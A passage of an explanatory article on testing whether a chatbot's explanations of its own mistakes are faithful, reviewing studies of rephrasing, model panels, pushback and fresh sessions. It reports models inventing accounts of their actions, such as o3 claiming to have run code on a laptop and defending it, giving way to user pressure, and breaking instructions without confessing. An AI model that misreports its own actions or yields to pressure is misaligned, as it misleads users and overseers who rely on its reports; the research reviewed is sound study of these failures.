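Even if a single run of matching explanations is weak evidence, consistency could still tell us something about a model's general reliability. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found that it was a sign of a generally less reliable model. They measured whether a model applies a concept the same way when it writes something and when it later checks what it wrote. For example, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answer it. They ran twelve such tests on ten models and 491 concepts, which gave 3,951 results.

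The researchers adjusted each score so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant perfect agreement. The models averaged 0.40 on the "none of the above" test, but 0.89 when they had to give a valid example of a concept and later recognise it as valid. The outcomes were fairly repeatable. When the researchers reran 200 of the tests five times each, an average of 92% of the runs gave the most common result for that test.

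They then compared consistency with a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. For each of 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, they calculated how often the model reproduced the known mistakes, and adjusted for its score on ordinary medical exam questions. More consistent models made more of the mistakes. The coefficient was 1.116, meaning the odds of reproducing a mistake were roughly three times as high at perfect consistency as at chance level. The link remained statistically significant (p = 0.036) when the researchers accounted for correlation between results from the same model or on the same concept.

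The link between consistency and mistakes holds across models but not within a single model. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model only with itself, the coefficient fell to 0.147, indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.66). They found no sign that a model made more or fewer mistakes on the concepts where it was more consistent. The shop's owner has one chatbot and wants to know which of its explanations to trust, so the within-model result is more relevant, and it gives the owner no basis for using consistency to decide.

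The cross-model result is based on only ten models, and it weakened substantially when the researchers left out a test of whether a model will write and then endorse an answer with incomplete reasoning. Some of the apparent consistency may also come from a tendency to approve any answer, including the model's own. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency. They also compared writing with checking, while the owner is comparing repeated explanations. The study is a reason not to treat consistency as a general mark of quality, but it can't be used to estimate s.

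### Whether a second model helps

If samples from one model share its biases, asking a different model helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues studied 71 models on a public leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

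Models also make the same errors in forecasting and law. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

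Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, work out how many independent opinions a panel is worth. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which of two replies was better, for 400 pairs of replies. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three models counted as 3 / (1 + 2 · 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company, so using different providers didn't help much. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three leading models alone, at 91.5% against 93.3%.

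Some results are more encouraging about asking a different model. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, of the questions on which one model kept repeating an error, a second model repeated the same error on only 9.6%. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Ning Liu (2026) compared resampling one model with asking a panel of four different ones. On 30 competition maths problems, a majority vote among twelve solutions per problem from one model was right for 36.7% of the problems, while the panel's favoured answer was right for 56.7%. On graduate-level science questions, the panel's advantage shrank to 2.6 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

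Ning Liu attributes the difference to how wrong answers are distributed. A maths problem has countless wrong answers, so models that err independently rarely give the same one. Multiple-choice questions have only a few, and common misconceptions make some of them more attractive. All four models gave the same wrong answer, an error no vote can catch, on 0% of the competition problems, 3% of the science questions and 14% of the questions in a broad knowledge test with ten options per question.

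A chatbot's explanation of its mistake is probably closer to the multiple-choice case, since only a few explanations sound natural. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' open-ended replies, but Schaeffer and colleagues measured similarities near the low end of that range for replies with different ideas. We therefore can't tell from these figures how often two models would give the same reason for a mistake.

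Even in a more varied panel, a second model could read the conversation but would have no access to the first model's internal state, like Nisbett and Bellows's observers. If it names the same cause, the owner learns that the cause is easy to guess from the text. Suppose a second model would agree with 50% of grounded explanations that survive the five draws, but with 70% of confabulated ones, because confabulated explanations are more often stock stories. If it agreed, the owner's belief that the explanation is grounded would then fall from 44% to 36%.

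A second model's explanation may be more useful when it disagrees with the chatbot's. It might point out that before the chatbot answered the refund question, the customer had suggested "two months", a detail the chatbot's explanation left out. That wouldn't show which cause produced the answer, but it would give the owner another possible cause to change when rerunning the question.

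## Rephrasing the question

Regenerating an explanation sends the same question each time, so it can't show how much the question influenced the stated cause. To find that out, the shop's owner can keep the conversation up to the wrong answer, change only the wording of "why did you say that?", and compare the replies. Nothing typed afterwards can change what made the chatbot say "60 days", so a report of that cause should stay the same however the question is worded, as long as it still asks about the same thing. If two wordings produce causes that can't both be true, at least one of the explanations is false.

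Models can give consistent reports when the text contains a definite fact to report. In an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers showed two models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. The text up to that point was the same in every run, so no run contained its own choice, and the models' later answers varied across the ten options. When the researchers wrote a secret choice into the context, both models reported it correctly in all 160 cases. When they also wrote in a reason, the models gave that reason. The shop's chatbot falls between these cases, because its context contains the answer it gave but no reason for it.

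### Three kinds of rewording

| Kind of rewording | Example | A reply it could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral paraphrase | "What led you to that answer?" | "I was relying on an outdated policy." |
| Changed presupposition | "Why did you ignore the policy?" instead of "Did you use the policy?" | "I answered from general knowledge without checking it." |
| Suggested cause | "Was it because I said I had two months?" | "Yes, I went along with what you said." |

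A neutral paraphrase asks for the same thing in other words. Replies vary even when the wording doesn't change, so the owner needs several for each version. In the earlier example, five of ten replies gave the confused windows as the cause. If only two of ten replies to a paraphrase did so, the owner couldn't conclude much, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 35% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts). A fall from five to none would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so it would be good evidence that the stated cause depends on the phrasing.

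"Why did you ignore the policy?" assumes that the chatbot ignored it, while "Did you use the policy?" leaves that open. The replies can differ and both be true. For example, the chatbot could answer the first question with "I overlooked the refund clause" and the second with "Yes, but I misread it". If it instead answered the first with "I answered without checking the policy", the two replies would contradict each other. This would suggest that the model took the premise from the question, but wouldn't show which reply is right.

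Answers are hardest to interpret when the question suggests a cause. If the owner asks whether the customer's "two months" influenced the chatbot, it might agree out of sycophancy, or because the question pointed to a real influence that its first explanation left out. Its agreement is weak evidence until the owner knows how readily it accepts false suggestions.

### A tool that did nothing

In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested the principle on models' reports of their own states, such as being frustrated or calm, rather than on their reasons for errors. Szeider uses "semantic invariance" to mean that a faithful report should stay the same if the surrounding text suggests something new but the situation hasn't changed.

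The models had to submit data to a validation check, not knowing that it was impossible to pass. The system rejected every submission with a new requirement. With each tool call, the models had to describe their current state and rate how unpleasant it was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In the main condition, they also had a tool that Szeider described as a reset for moments of "elevated processing strain or resistance". Using it produced a message that the reset was complete, but changed nothing about the task. In the control condition, they had a neutrally described status check instead.

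GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 each did ten runs in each of five conditions, at temperature 0. None of the 200 runs succeeded. Even so, the models' ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points between using the relief tool and making the next call. Two further conditions separated the tool's description from the message it returned. The table shows the average fall in each case.

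| Model | Relief tool | Neutral tool | Relief description, neutral message | Neutral description, relief message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.48 | 0.00 | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.52 | 0.30 | 1.65 | 1.61 |
| Grok 4 | 1.38 | 0.57 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The description alone produced the fall in all four models. The message alone had no effect on GPT-5.1 but had as large an effect as the description on Gemini. The difference between the relief tool and the neutral one could have been due to chance for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were already near 2 and had little room to fall.

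The models chose when to call the tools, which complicates the comparison. The relief tool was meant for moments of strain, so they may have used it when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. Szeider answers that the models also chose when to use the neutral tool, but nothing in that tool's description tied it to strain. Comparing whole sessions avoids the problem, since Szeider decided which tool each session had. Grok's average rating rose by 1.26 points with the relief tool and by 2.78 with the neutral one between the first ten calls and the calls after the fortieth. The other three models' ratings also rose less with the relief tool, though the difference was small for Gemini.

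In the last condition, Szeider told the models that words such as "strain" and "baseline" were cosmetic and that their ratings should reflect only whether submissions were succeeding. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after they used the relief tool. Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable result. So the instruction failed in two models, and we can't tell from this experiment whether it would have worked in the other two.

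Szeider gives two readings of the results. The models' internal states may not have changed, in which case the reports were unfaithful and merely matched the story of relief. Or the description may have changed the models' processing, much as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain, and the reports may have described that change correctly. Szeider's data can't distinguish the two, but either way the ratings are poor evidence of how the task is going.

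The placebo reading is much less plausible for explanations of past mistakes. A soothing description might change a model's present state, but a later question can't change why a chatbot said "60 days" several messages earlier. The experiment also differs from rephrasing because it changed the text around the request for a rating, not the request itself. Of the three kinds of rewording, it is most like a suggested cause.

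### Reports that hold steady

Other self-reports seem much more stable. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 100. In one version, the model gave only this rating and a short comment. In the other, run in a separate session, it first rated its interest, eagerness for the challenge, confidence, fear of doing badly, and sense of the task's value. The two motivation scores had an average correlation of 0.84 across tasks, nearly as high as the 0.88 between two repeats of the first version. But both versions asked "how motivated are you" in almost the same words, so they tested the effect of the surrounding questions more than the effect of rephrasing.

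Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, tested rewording on logic puzzles rather than self-explanations. Each puzzle listed who could contact whom and asked whether one person could reach another. The researchers had a model reword the questions but kept the listed facts unchanged. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini answered puzzles of the same type almost always "yes" or almost always "no". Weaker models such as Llama 3.1 split their answers more evenly.

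These results are compatible with Szeider's, partly because Szeider kept the task the same and looked for changes in level, whereas a correlation across tasks is unaffected when every score shifts equally. If three tasks score 30, 50 and 80 in one framing and 10, 30 and 60 in another, the correlation is exactly 1, although every score has dropped by 20 points. Nahum and colleagues found both shifts in level and high correlations in the same models. They put a sentence before the task, such as a promise of $1,000 for success or a warning that effort would make no real difference. Sentences meant to motivate raised the ratings, and discouraging ones lowered them by more. Yet when the researchers repeated a rating with the same sentence, the average correlation between the two ratings was still 0.86.

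The reports that stayed steady could also be based on information in the text. The logic puzzles supplied every fact the models needed, and in the motivation study, the description alone showed that counting to a billion is tedious. When Nahum and colleagues asked people how motivated a typical human would be to do 60 of the tasks, their answers correlated at 0.47 with the models' ratings, so some of the stability may come from common ideas about which tasks are dull. The shop's chatbot has no such text about its reasons, so the wording of the question can affect its reply more.

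Summary figures can also hide changes in individual answers. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed between 8% and 23% of the answers.

Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, compared small models' medical explanations across repeated and paraphrased prompts, and reported consistency scores between 0.964 and 0.999. However, their score is one minus the variance in how similar each explanation is to an expert's, and that variance is nearly always small. In one of their examples, a coherent explanation had a similarity of 0.87 and a gibberish one had 0.32, but the pair would still score about 0.93. Two explanations that named different causes would score a perfect 1 if they were equally similar to the expert's.

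### Rewording a request for reasons

The most direct test would keep a model's mistake fixed and vary only the wording of the question about why the model made it, but such experiments are hard to find. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that faithfulness tests rarely measure sensitivity to the prompt separately. The closest evidence comes from studies that reworded other requests for self-explanation.

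Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, gave models only part of the material for a task, such as a film's plot summary without its poster. The models had to name the film's genres and predict what they would answer if they had the missing part. The researchers then supplied that part and checked the prediction. For two models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, they worded the request in five ways. The original wording hinted that the models were expected to repeat their current answer if the missing part would add nothing. The table gives the median percentage of cases in which the models predicted a different answer, and the percentage in which the answer actually changed.

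| Task | Original wording | Hint removed | Neutral rewording | Change and no change "equally expected" | Options in reverse order | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 10.3 | 32.0 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 9.7 | 68.8 |
| Driving scenes | 6.7 | 6.7 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 5.7 | 25.7 |
| Symmetry of a function | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Flow through a network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.9 |

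Removing one sentence tripled the predicted rate of change for film genres, but the actual rate was still more than twice the new prediction. On the function and network tasks, the prediction was zero in every wording, so it was stable but wrong. The models generally read the text in those tasks better than the picture, although zero was a reasonable guess because both contained the same information. All of these were predictions about missing material, whereas the shop's chatbot has to explain something it has already done.

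In *LEX-EC*, Harbison and Goel (2026) had GPT-4o-mini read 226 students' introductions, judge whether each writer was extraverted and explain its judgment. With an ordinary request for reasons, 50.0% of the explanations cited only linguistic evidence, such as style or emotional tone. When the researchers told the model to prioritise that kind of evidence, the share rose to 67.7%. Explanations of either kind accompanied both right and wrong judgments. But the instruction came before the judgment, so it may have changed the evidence the model used as well as the evidence it cited. Only one person sorted the explanations.

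The shop's owner can avoid this ambiguity by leaving the wrong answer in place and rewording only the question that follows it. Changing the original request can change the answer too. When Javadov and colleagues asked for a self-report along with the genres, instead of the genres alone, the answer changed for a median of about 60% of inputs in the tests with only a plot summary or a poster. A single added or dropped genre counted as a change, but even then an explanation of the new answer wouldn't explain the old one.

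A more elaborate question may also produce explanations that look better but are less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit a text just enough to change their own classification of it. When the models first had to identify the key evidence for their original classification, their edits overlapped more with passages that people had marked as important, but were less likely to change the classification. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that these edits reflected the structure of the prompt. An owner who asks the chatbot to "identify the policy clause that misled you, then explain the error" may likewise get a neat explanation based on a clause that had no effect.

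### Matched pairs and a false cause

A more informative test uses pairs of questions with opposite presuppositions, along with a question about something that didn't happen. The owner sends each question in a separate copy of the conversation, as when regenerating a reply. Ten replies to each question are enough to reveal large differences.

| Question | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|
| "What led you to say 60 days?" | Nothing about the cause |
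| "How did you arrive at 60 days?" | Nothing about the cause |
| "Why did the 60-day exchange window affect your answer?" | The window mattered |
| "Why did the 60-day exchange window have no effect on your answer?" | The window didn't matter |
| "Why did the holiday returns notice affect your answer?" | A notice that doesn't exist |

Comparing the replies to the two open questions shows how much a neutral paraphrase changes them. The exchange-window questions contradict each other, so the chatbot shouldn't regularly say yes to both. "Did you use the policy?" and "Did you ignore the policy?" would be a worse pair, because a chatbot could use one clause of the policy and ignore another.

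Let a be the share of replies that accept that the window mattered, and b the share that accept that it didn't. If a + b is well above 1, the chatbot is agreeing with whatever the question assumes. When nearly every reply accepts or rejects the premise outright, and the tendency to agree adds the same amount to both shares, the owner can cancel it out with

(a + 1 − b) / 2

For example, if nine of ten replies accept that the exchange window mattered and seven of ten accept that it didn't, the result is (0.9 + 1 − 0.7) / 2 = 0.6. The chatbot therefore barely favours the exchange window, although the nine acceptances alone would suggest strong support for it.

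Wu and colleagues used a similar method to cancel out a preference for "yes" or "no", asking each logic question in both a direct and a logically reversed form. On ten-name puzzles with a missing link, GPT-4.1 got the main question wrong but an easier follow-up right 41.5% of the time when the questions were direct, and only 17.4% of the time when they were reversed.

The question about the holiday notice tests how readily the chatbot explains something that never happened, as ChatGPT did when it apologised for advice about the giraffe that it had never given. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar test of 15 models. After a model had chosen between two responses, the researchers calmly thanked it for preferring the one it had rejected. Separately, they stated its choice correctly but urged it to reconsider. The shop's owner should also test false premises and pressure separately,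 because pressing the chatbot is a different check.

It also helps to add a sentence such as "it's fine to say that you can't tell" to every question. Without it, the chatbot may treat a "why" question as a demand for a cause. The wording has to be identical each time, since Javadov and colleagues' results show that a single sentence of this kind can change the replies.

A chatbot can fairly easily reject a nonexistent notice, because it can read the whole context and see that the notice isn't there. The exchange window does appear in the policy, and the text alone can't settle whether it affected the answer. A harder control would use something that is in the context but came too late to affect the answer. The owner could add a customer message such as "my order number is 6060" after the wrong answer in every copy of the conversation, then ask why the order number affected the answer. If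 the chatbot accepts the order number as a cause about as often as it accepts the exchange window, its acceptance of the window is no evidence that the window was the cause. If it rejects the order number but consistently names the window, the question's wording is a less likely source of the explanation, though the chatbot could still be repeating a stock excuse.

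## Asking again in the same conversation

The easiest way to test a doubtful explanation is to question it in the chat, for example by asking "are you sure that's why?" This check is also the hardest to interpret, because the chatbot's context now contains its first explanation and the user's doubt, and either can affect the reply. The chatbot may anchor on the first explanation and repeat or defend it, or it may change its answer to agree with the user, which is sycophancy. It is therefore hard to tell from the second answer whether the first explanation was correct.

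Most research on these two pressures tests answers to factual questions, because researchers can mark those right or wrong. Very little tests the reasons a model gives for an earlier mistake.

### Both pressures in one experiment

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured the two pressures separately. They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then showed them advice attributed to a second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy. The second model was fictional, so the researchers could choose whether its advice agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. In half the trials the first model could see its original answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

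Gemma 3 12B, the main model tested, changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank. Changes were much more common when the advice opposed its answer, at 85.0% for hidden answers and 39.2% for visible ones.

Some of those changes were reasonable, since the advice was supposed to be informative. To find out how many, the researchers compared the model's confidence with what Bayes' rule would recommend. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

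0.8 · 0.3 / (0.8 · 0.3 + 0.2 · 0.7) ≈ 63%

and it should keep its answer. With the answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. A fall of that size would take the model in this example to about 37%, and it would switch. Supporting advice moved its confidence by only about 1.1 times the right amount.

Anchoring also depended on whose answer the model was told it was reading. When the researchers attributed the first answer to a different model, Gemma changed it about as often when it was visible (33.2%) as when it was hidden (31.3%). On an easy task, Gemma changed its own visible answer 8.8% of the time, but when the researchers replaced its correct answer with a wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't just copying the answer it saw.

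A user who presses a chatbot triggers both effects at once and sees only the net result. The effects may differ in size for explanations, because the model here was choosing between two options and was challenged by a supposed expert, not a customer.

### When models give way

In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models' answers and found that accuracy dropped. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) extended the challenge to nine turns, repeating the same short message each time without adding information. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice maths problems at the first answer and at its lowest point afterwards.

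| Repeated message | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 30.3% → 24.6% | 40.7% → 30.1% |
| "Are you sure?" | 31.6% → 26.8% | 41.4% → 36.4% |
| "You are wrong" | 31.5% → 19.1% | 41.0% → 29.1% |

When the researchers repeated the question nine times without any challenge, Gemini's accuracy moved by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so the challenges caused most of the decline. But these are small, older models that got most of the problems wrong to begin with. GPT-4o did better in a version that also reworded the question each time. On general knowledge questions, its accuracy fell from 89.5% to 84.1% when it was told it was wrong.

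He and colleagues described the changes with a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. If a correct answer becomes wrong with probability a at each turn, and a wrong answer becomes correct with probability b, accuracy approaches b / (a + b) over many turns, whatever it was at the start. The formula is a good reason not to keep challenging a chatbot until its explanation stops changing. Suppose a chatbot's first explanation has a 50% chance of being true, and each challenge makes it drop a true explanation 30% of the time but replace a false one with the truth only 10% of the time. The chance that its current explanation is true falls to 40% after one challenge and 34% after two, and approaches 25% with further challenges.

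The chain's long-run figures are extrapolations. For Gemini with the prompt "Are you sure?", the chain predicts an eventual accuracy of 25.8%, well below the lowest accuracy the researchers observed.

A November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London, *Can we trust AI on climate information?*, put current models under stronger pressure. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and then by presenting fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some of its correct answers. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

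About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement, which was the mildest challenge and the one a customer is most likely to use. Many answers never changed, so the first disagreement overturned fewer than eight in ten of all answers. The researchers challenged only correct answers, so they could not count cases where pushing back would have helped.

*SPINE* (2026) also counts a collapse on a false premise or an unethical request only if the model stated the correct position first. Every model tested collapsed more often with more turns. Among the commercial models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 collapsed least. *SPINE* suggests that models resist stereotypes better than false claims because developers train them to refuse stereotypes but not to defend a correct fact against a persistent user. If so, a chatbot probably has even less training in defending a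 correct account of its own mistake.

### Newer models that hold firm

Other tests suggest that models are becoming less likely to give in to pressure. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, tested 60 models from 13 companies in scripted conversations where a user pressed them for four turns. In one, a maths teacher insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and becomes contemptuous. In others, the user wants a fake doctor's note or approval for a reckless plan. Newer models gave in less often, with a correlation of −0.67 between release date and the share of conversations in which a model gave in. More capable models also gave in less, but capability and release date are so closely correlated that Parikh couldn't tell which mattered.

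These results don't contradict the UNESCO experiment. Parikh's users mostly insisted or pleaded, whereas UNESCO's researchers went as far as inventing evidence. A model's confidence may also be lower on a disputed point in climate science than on 5 × 9.

The most relevant exception for self-explanations is a conversation about a student who wants to leave nursing school in the last semester to run an online shop. Models gave in to the user in 83% of these conversations, and all nine OpenAI models released in 2026 did so in both runs. After GPT-6 Sol gave two sensible warnings, the user complained that everyone was being negative. The model apologised for concentrating on the risks, and after another complaint it wrote, "I missed what you were asking for". Parikh notes that a reasonable person might do the same, and that nothing the model said was false. Still, the model called its warnings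 a mistake only after the user objected to them. A model that always stands by 5 × 9 = 45 may therefore change its account of its own conduct to suit the user.

### Why a changed answer isn't always surrender

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tried to separate giving in to pushback from other reasons for changing an answer. They took a question and a model's answer, added one line of pushback, and asked for the answer again. Then they repeated the test with that line deleted and nothing else changed. The effect of the pushback is the difference in how often the model changed its answer. They ran about 760,000 of these replays on eleven leading models, using 240 short moral dilemmas and a set of arithmetic problems.

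It mattered a great deal whether the pushback stated the opposite opinion or only disputed the answer. How easily a model gave way to one kind was almost unrelated to how easily it gave way to the other, with an average rank correlation of −0.01 on the moral dilemmas. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate of change by 25.5 percentage points, while a mild dispute raised it by only 4.0. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opposing opinion raised the rate by 13.1 points and the mild dispute by 21.7. So "I think it was because I said two months" and "that doesn't sound right" are different tests, and a chatbot that resists one may give way to the other.

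Models also changed their answers much more often when those answers were already split. On the ten dilemmas where Sonnet 5's answers were most evenly split, the opposing opinion raised the rate at which it changed its answer by 91.7 points. Claude Opus 5 was the exception and didn't change its answers even on dilemmas where they were split. A chatbot's explanations for a mistake often vary in the same way. In the earlier example, the shop's chatbot gave three different causes in ten draws, so even mild pushback might change its explanation.

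But the chatbot's explanation might also change for a reason unrelated to the user. When Huang and Zhang put a model's less common answer into the conversation, nine of ten models became 33 to 77 percentage points more likely to switch, almost regardless of what the user's line said. They were mostly returning to the answer they usually gave. Suppose the customer got the "industry practice" explanation, which came up in two of the ten draws. If the chatbot responds to a challenge by saying that it confused the two windows, it may be giving its most common explanation. That would look like a confession under pressure, but asking again without a challenge might have produced the same explanation.

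On arithmetic problems, some changes were real corrections. Under most kinds of polite pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed new working in 70% to 91% of replies, compared with 15% without pushback. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with working ended on the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and when given an opposing opinion, it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. In one case it said it was recalculating but showed no calculation and gave a new wrong value, so its statement about what it was doing seems to have been as unreliable as its answer.

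Recalculation is the part of these findings that applies least well to explanations. A model can redo a sum because the problem is still on the page, but the shop's conversation doesn't record why the chatbot said "60 days". Pushback may still improve an explanation if the first one overlooked something visible, such as the customer's mention of two months. If the cause isn't visible in the text, there is much less reason to expect the second explanation to be better.

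### When the story stays the same

The shop's chatbot might instead repeat that it confused the windows, however often the owner objects. Huang and Zhang's results suggest that having written a reason makes this more likely. They measured how often models abandoned their less common answers, relative to how often the models would have done so by ignoring the conversation and drawing a new answer. Without pushback, models switched 53% as often when the context contained only their verdict, and 37% to 40% as often when it also contained a written rationale.

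The rationale gave less protection against pushback, reducing the effect of an opposing opinion by only about 3 percentage points on average across nine models. Much of that protection remained when the researchers replaced the rationale with filler of the same length that claimed careful thought but contained no argument. In a smaller arithmetic test, they planted a derivation with one wrong step in Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer. When the user disputed the result, the model was less likely to correct it than when the conversation contained only the wrong value.

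Two other studies come closer to testing explanations. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* adapted memory and evaluation tasks from psychology for 19 models, and found that models' accounts of the options can favour whichever one they chose first. In *Kernels of selfhood* (2025), GPT-4o wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, and its stated attitude to him then moved towards the essay's view. It moved much further when the prompt gave GPT-4o an apparent choice of which essay to write. In both studies, text the model had already produced influenced its later account of what it thought. A chatbot that has blamed its mistake on the two windows could be influenced by that answer in the same way.

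The best-known case of doubling down involves OpenAI's o3. In April 2025, Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. In over 1,000 conversations, Transluce's researchers and automated agents looked for false claims by the model about its own actions. The model often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so, and defended the claim when challenged. In 71 transcripts it said it had run the code on a laptop. In one conversation it presented a number as prime, and when the user showed that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying error. The conversations were designed to provoke such claims, so the 71 transcripts can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users would have seen them.

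Transluce proposed several causes. Training may have rewarded correct final answers without penalising invented accounts of how the model reached them, or the model may have learned to expect tools that weren't available in these tests. Another possible cause applies only to follow-up questions. The software removed o3's hidden reasoning from the context after each turn, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, o3 could only say that the reasoning was gone or make up a plausible account.

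Missing reasoning can't explain a false claim in the first reply, but it could explain why the model kept adding details when questioned. Transluce didn't test these explanations against one another, and the transcripts can't separate the effect of missing reasoning from the effect of the claim already made in the conversation. They do show that a chatbot can keep defending a story that is certainly false, since o3 had no laptop.

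### Training a model to answer the follow-up honestly

A developer can also try to change how a model responds to the follow-up question. OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model gets a further message asking for a confession, a report on which instructions it was supposed to follow, whether it followed them, and where it was unsure. During training, another model grades the confession only on honesty. This grade doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

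In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

Confessions are still a more promising follow-up than "are you sure?", because the training is meant to remove the incentive to defend the first answer. But they mainly cover what the model did, not why. A judge can often read the transcript to check whether a model followed an instruction, and reward an honest confession accordingly. For the shop's chatbot, a judge could confirm the confession "I gave the wrong refund period", but would have no record for checking the explanation "because I confused the two windows". Training on such explanations could reward the ones the judge finds most convincing.

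### Testing the pressure itself

An owner with access to the conversation's text can use Huang and Zhang's method to measure both pressures. The owner makes copies of the conversation that differ in two ways. Half of them keep the chatbot's first explanation, which is that the two windows were the cause. In the other half, the owner changes the stated cause to the customer's mention of two months. The next message is either a plain request to explain again or a challenge, such as "I don't think that's the reason". The challenge shouldn't suggest another cause, since that would be a different kind of pressure.

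Suppose the owner samples ten replies for each version, and every reply cites one of the two causes. The invented results below show how many cite the windows.

| First explanation in the conversation | After a plain request | After a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The two windows | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| The customer's two months | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The replies to the plain requests show anchoring, since 90% blame the windows when the earlier explanation did and 30% when it did not, with nothing else changed. The challenge raises the share of replies that abandon the windows explanation from 10% to 60%, and the share that abandon the other from 30% to 70%. Since the chatbot often abandons either explanation when challenged, its retraction is poor evidence that the first one was false.

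If the model dropped the explanation about the customer's two months much more readily than the one about the windows, the difference could come from a trace of the real cause, but it could equally come from the windows being the more obvious guess.

Some chatbots let users edit their own messages, so the customer can replace the challenge with "please explain again why you said 60 days" and compare the two replies. If the explanation changes even without the challenge, the customer's doubt probably didn't cause the change.

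## Asking in a fresh session

A fresh session leaves out the chatbot's first explanation, the user's doubts, and anything else the user doesn't paste in. The result depends on what the new session receives and which model runs it.

| What the new session gets | What it leaves out | What a match shows | What a mismatch shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a question about an ability or a rule | The whole old conversation | The claim doesn't depend on the old conversation, but the model may always get it wrong | At least one of the two claims is false, if the set-up is the same |
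| The transcript, with the same model | The first explanation, the user's challenge and any text the user couldn't copy | The visible text is enough to produce the stated cause | The old explanation depended on missing text, the format or chance |
| The transcript, with a different model | All of that, plus the first model's training | Another model can guess the cause too | The two models may just favour different explanations |

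### Checking a claim without the transcript

Suppose the shop's chatbot explains its mistake by saying that it can't open the returns policy once a conversation has started. If that is true, it should also be true in a new chat with the same shop. The customer can start one and ask whether the chatbot can open the policy during a conversation, without mentioning the refund, so that the earlier explanation doesn't influence the answer. If the answer is yes, one of the two statements is false. If it is no, both answers may be wrong in the same way, so it is safer to test the ability directly or read the shop's documentation.

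In a new session without the transcript, a chatbot can't reveal why it said "60 days". If it offers a reason anyway, as ChatGPT did when it apologised for the giraffe advice, it has invented one.

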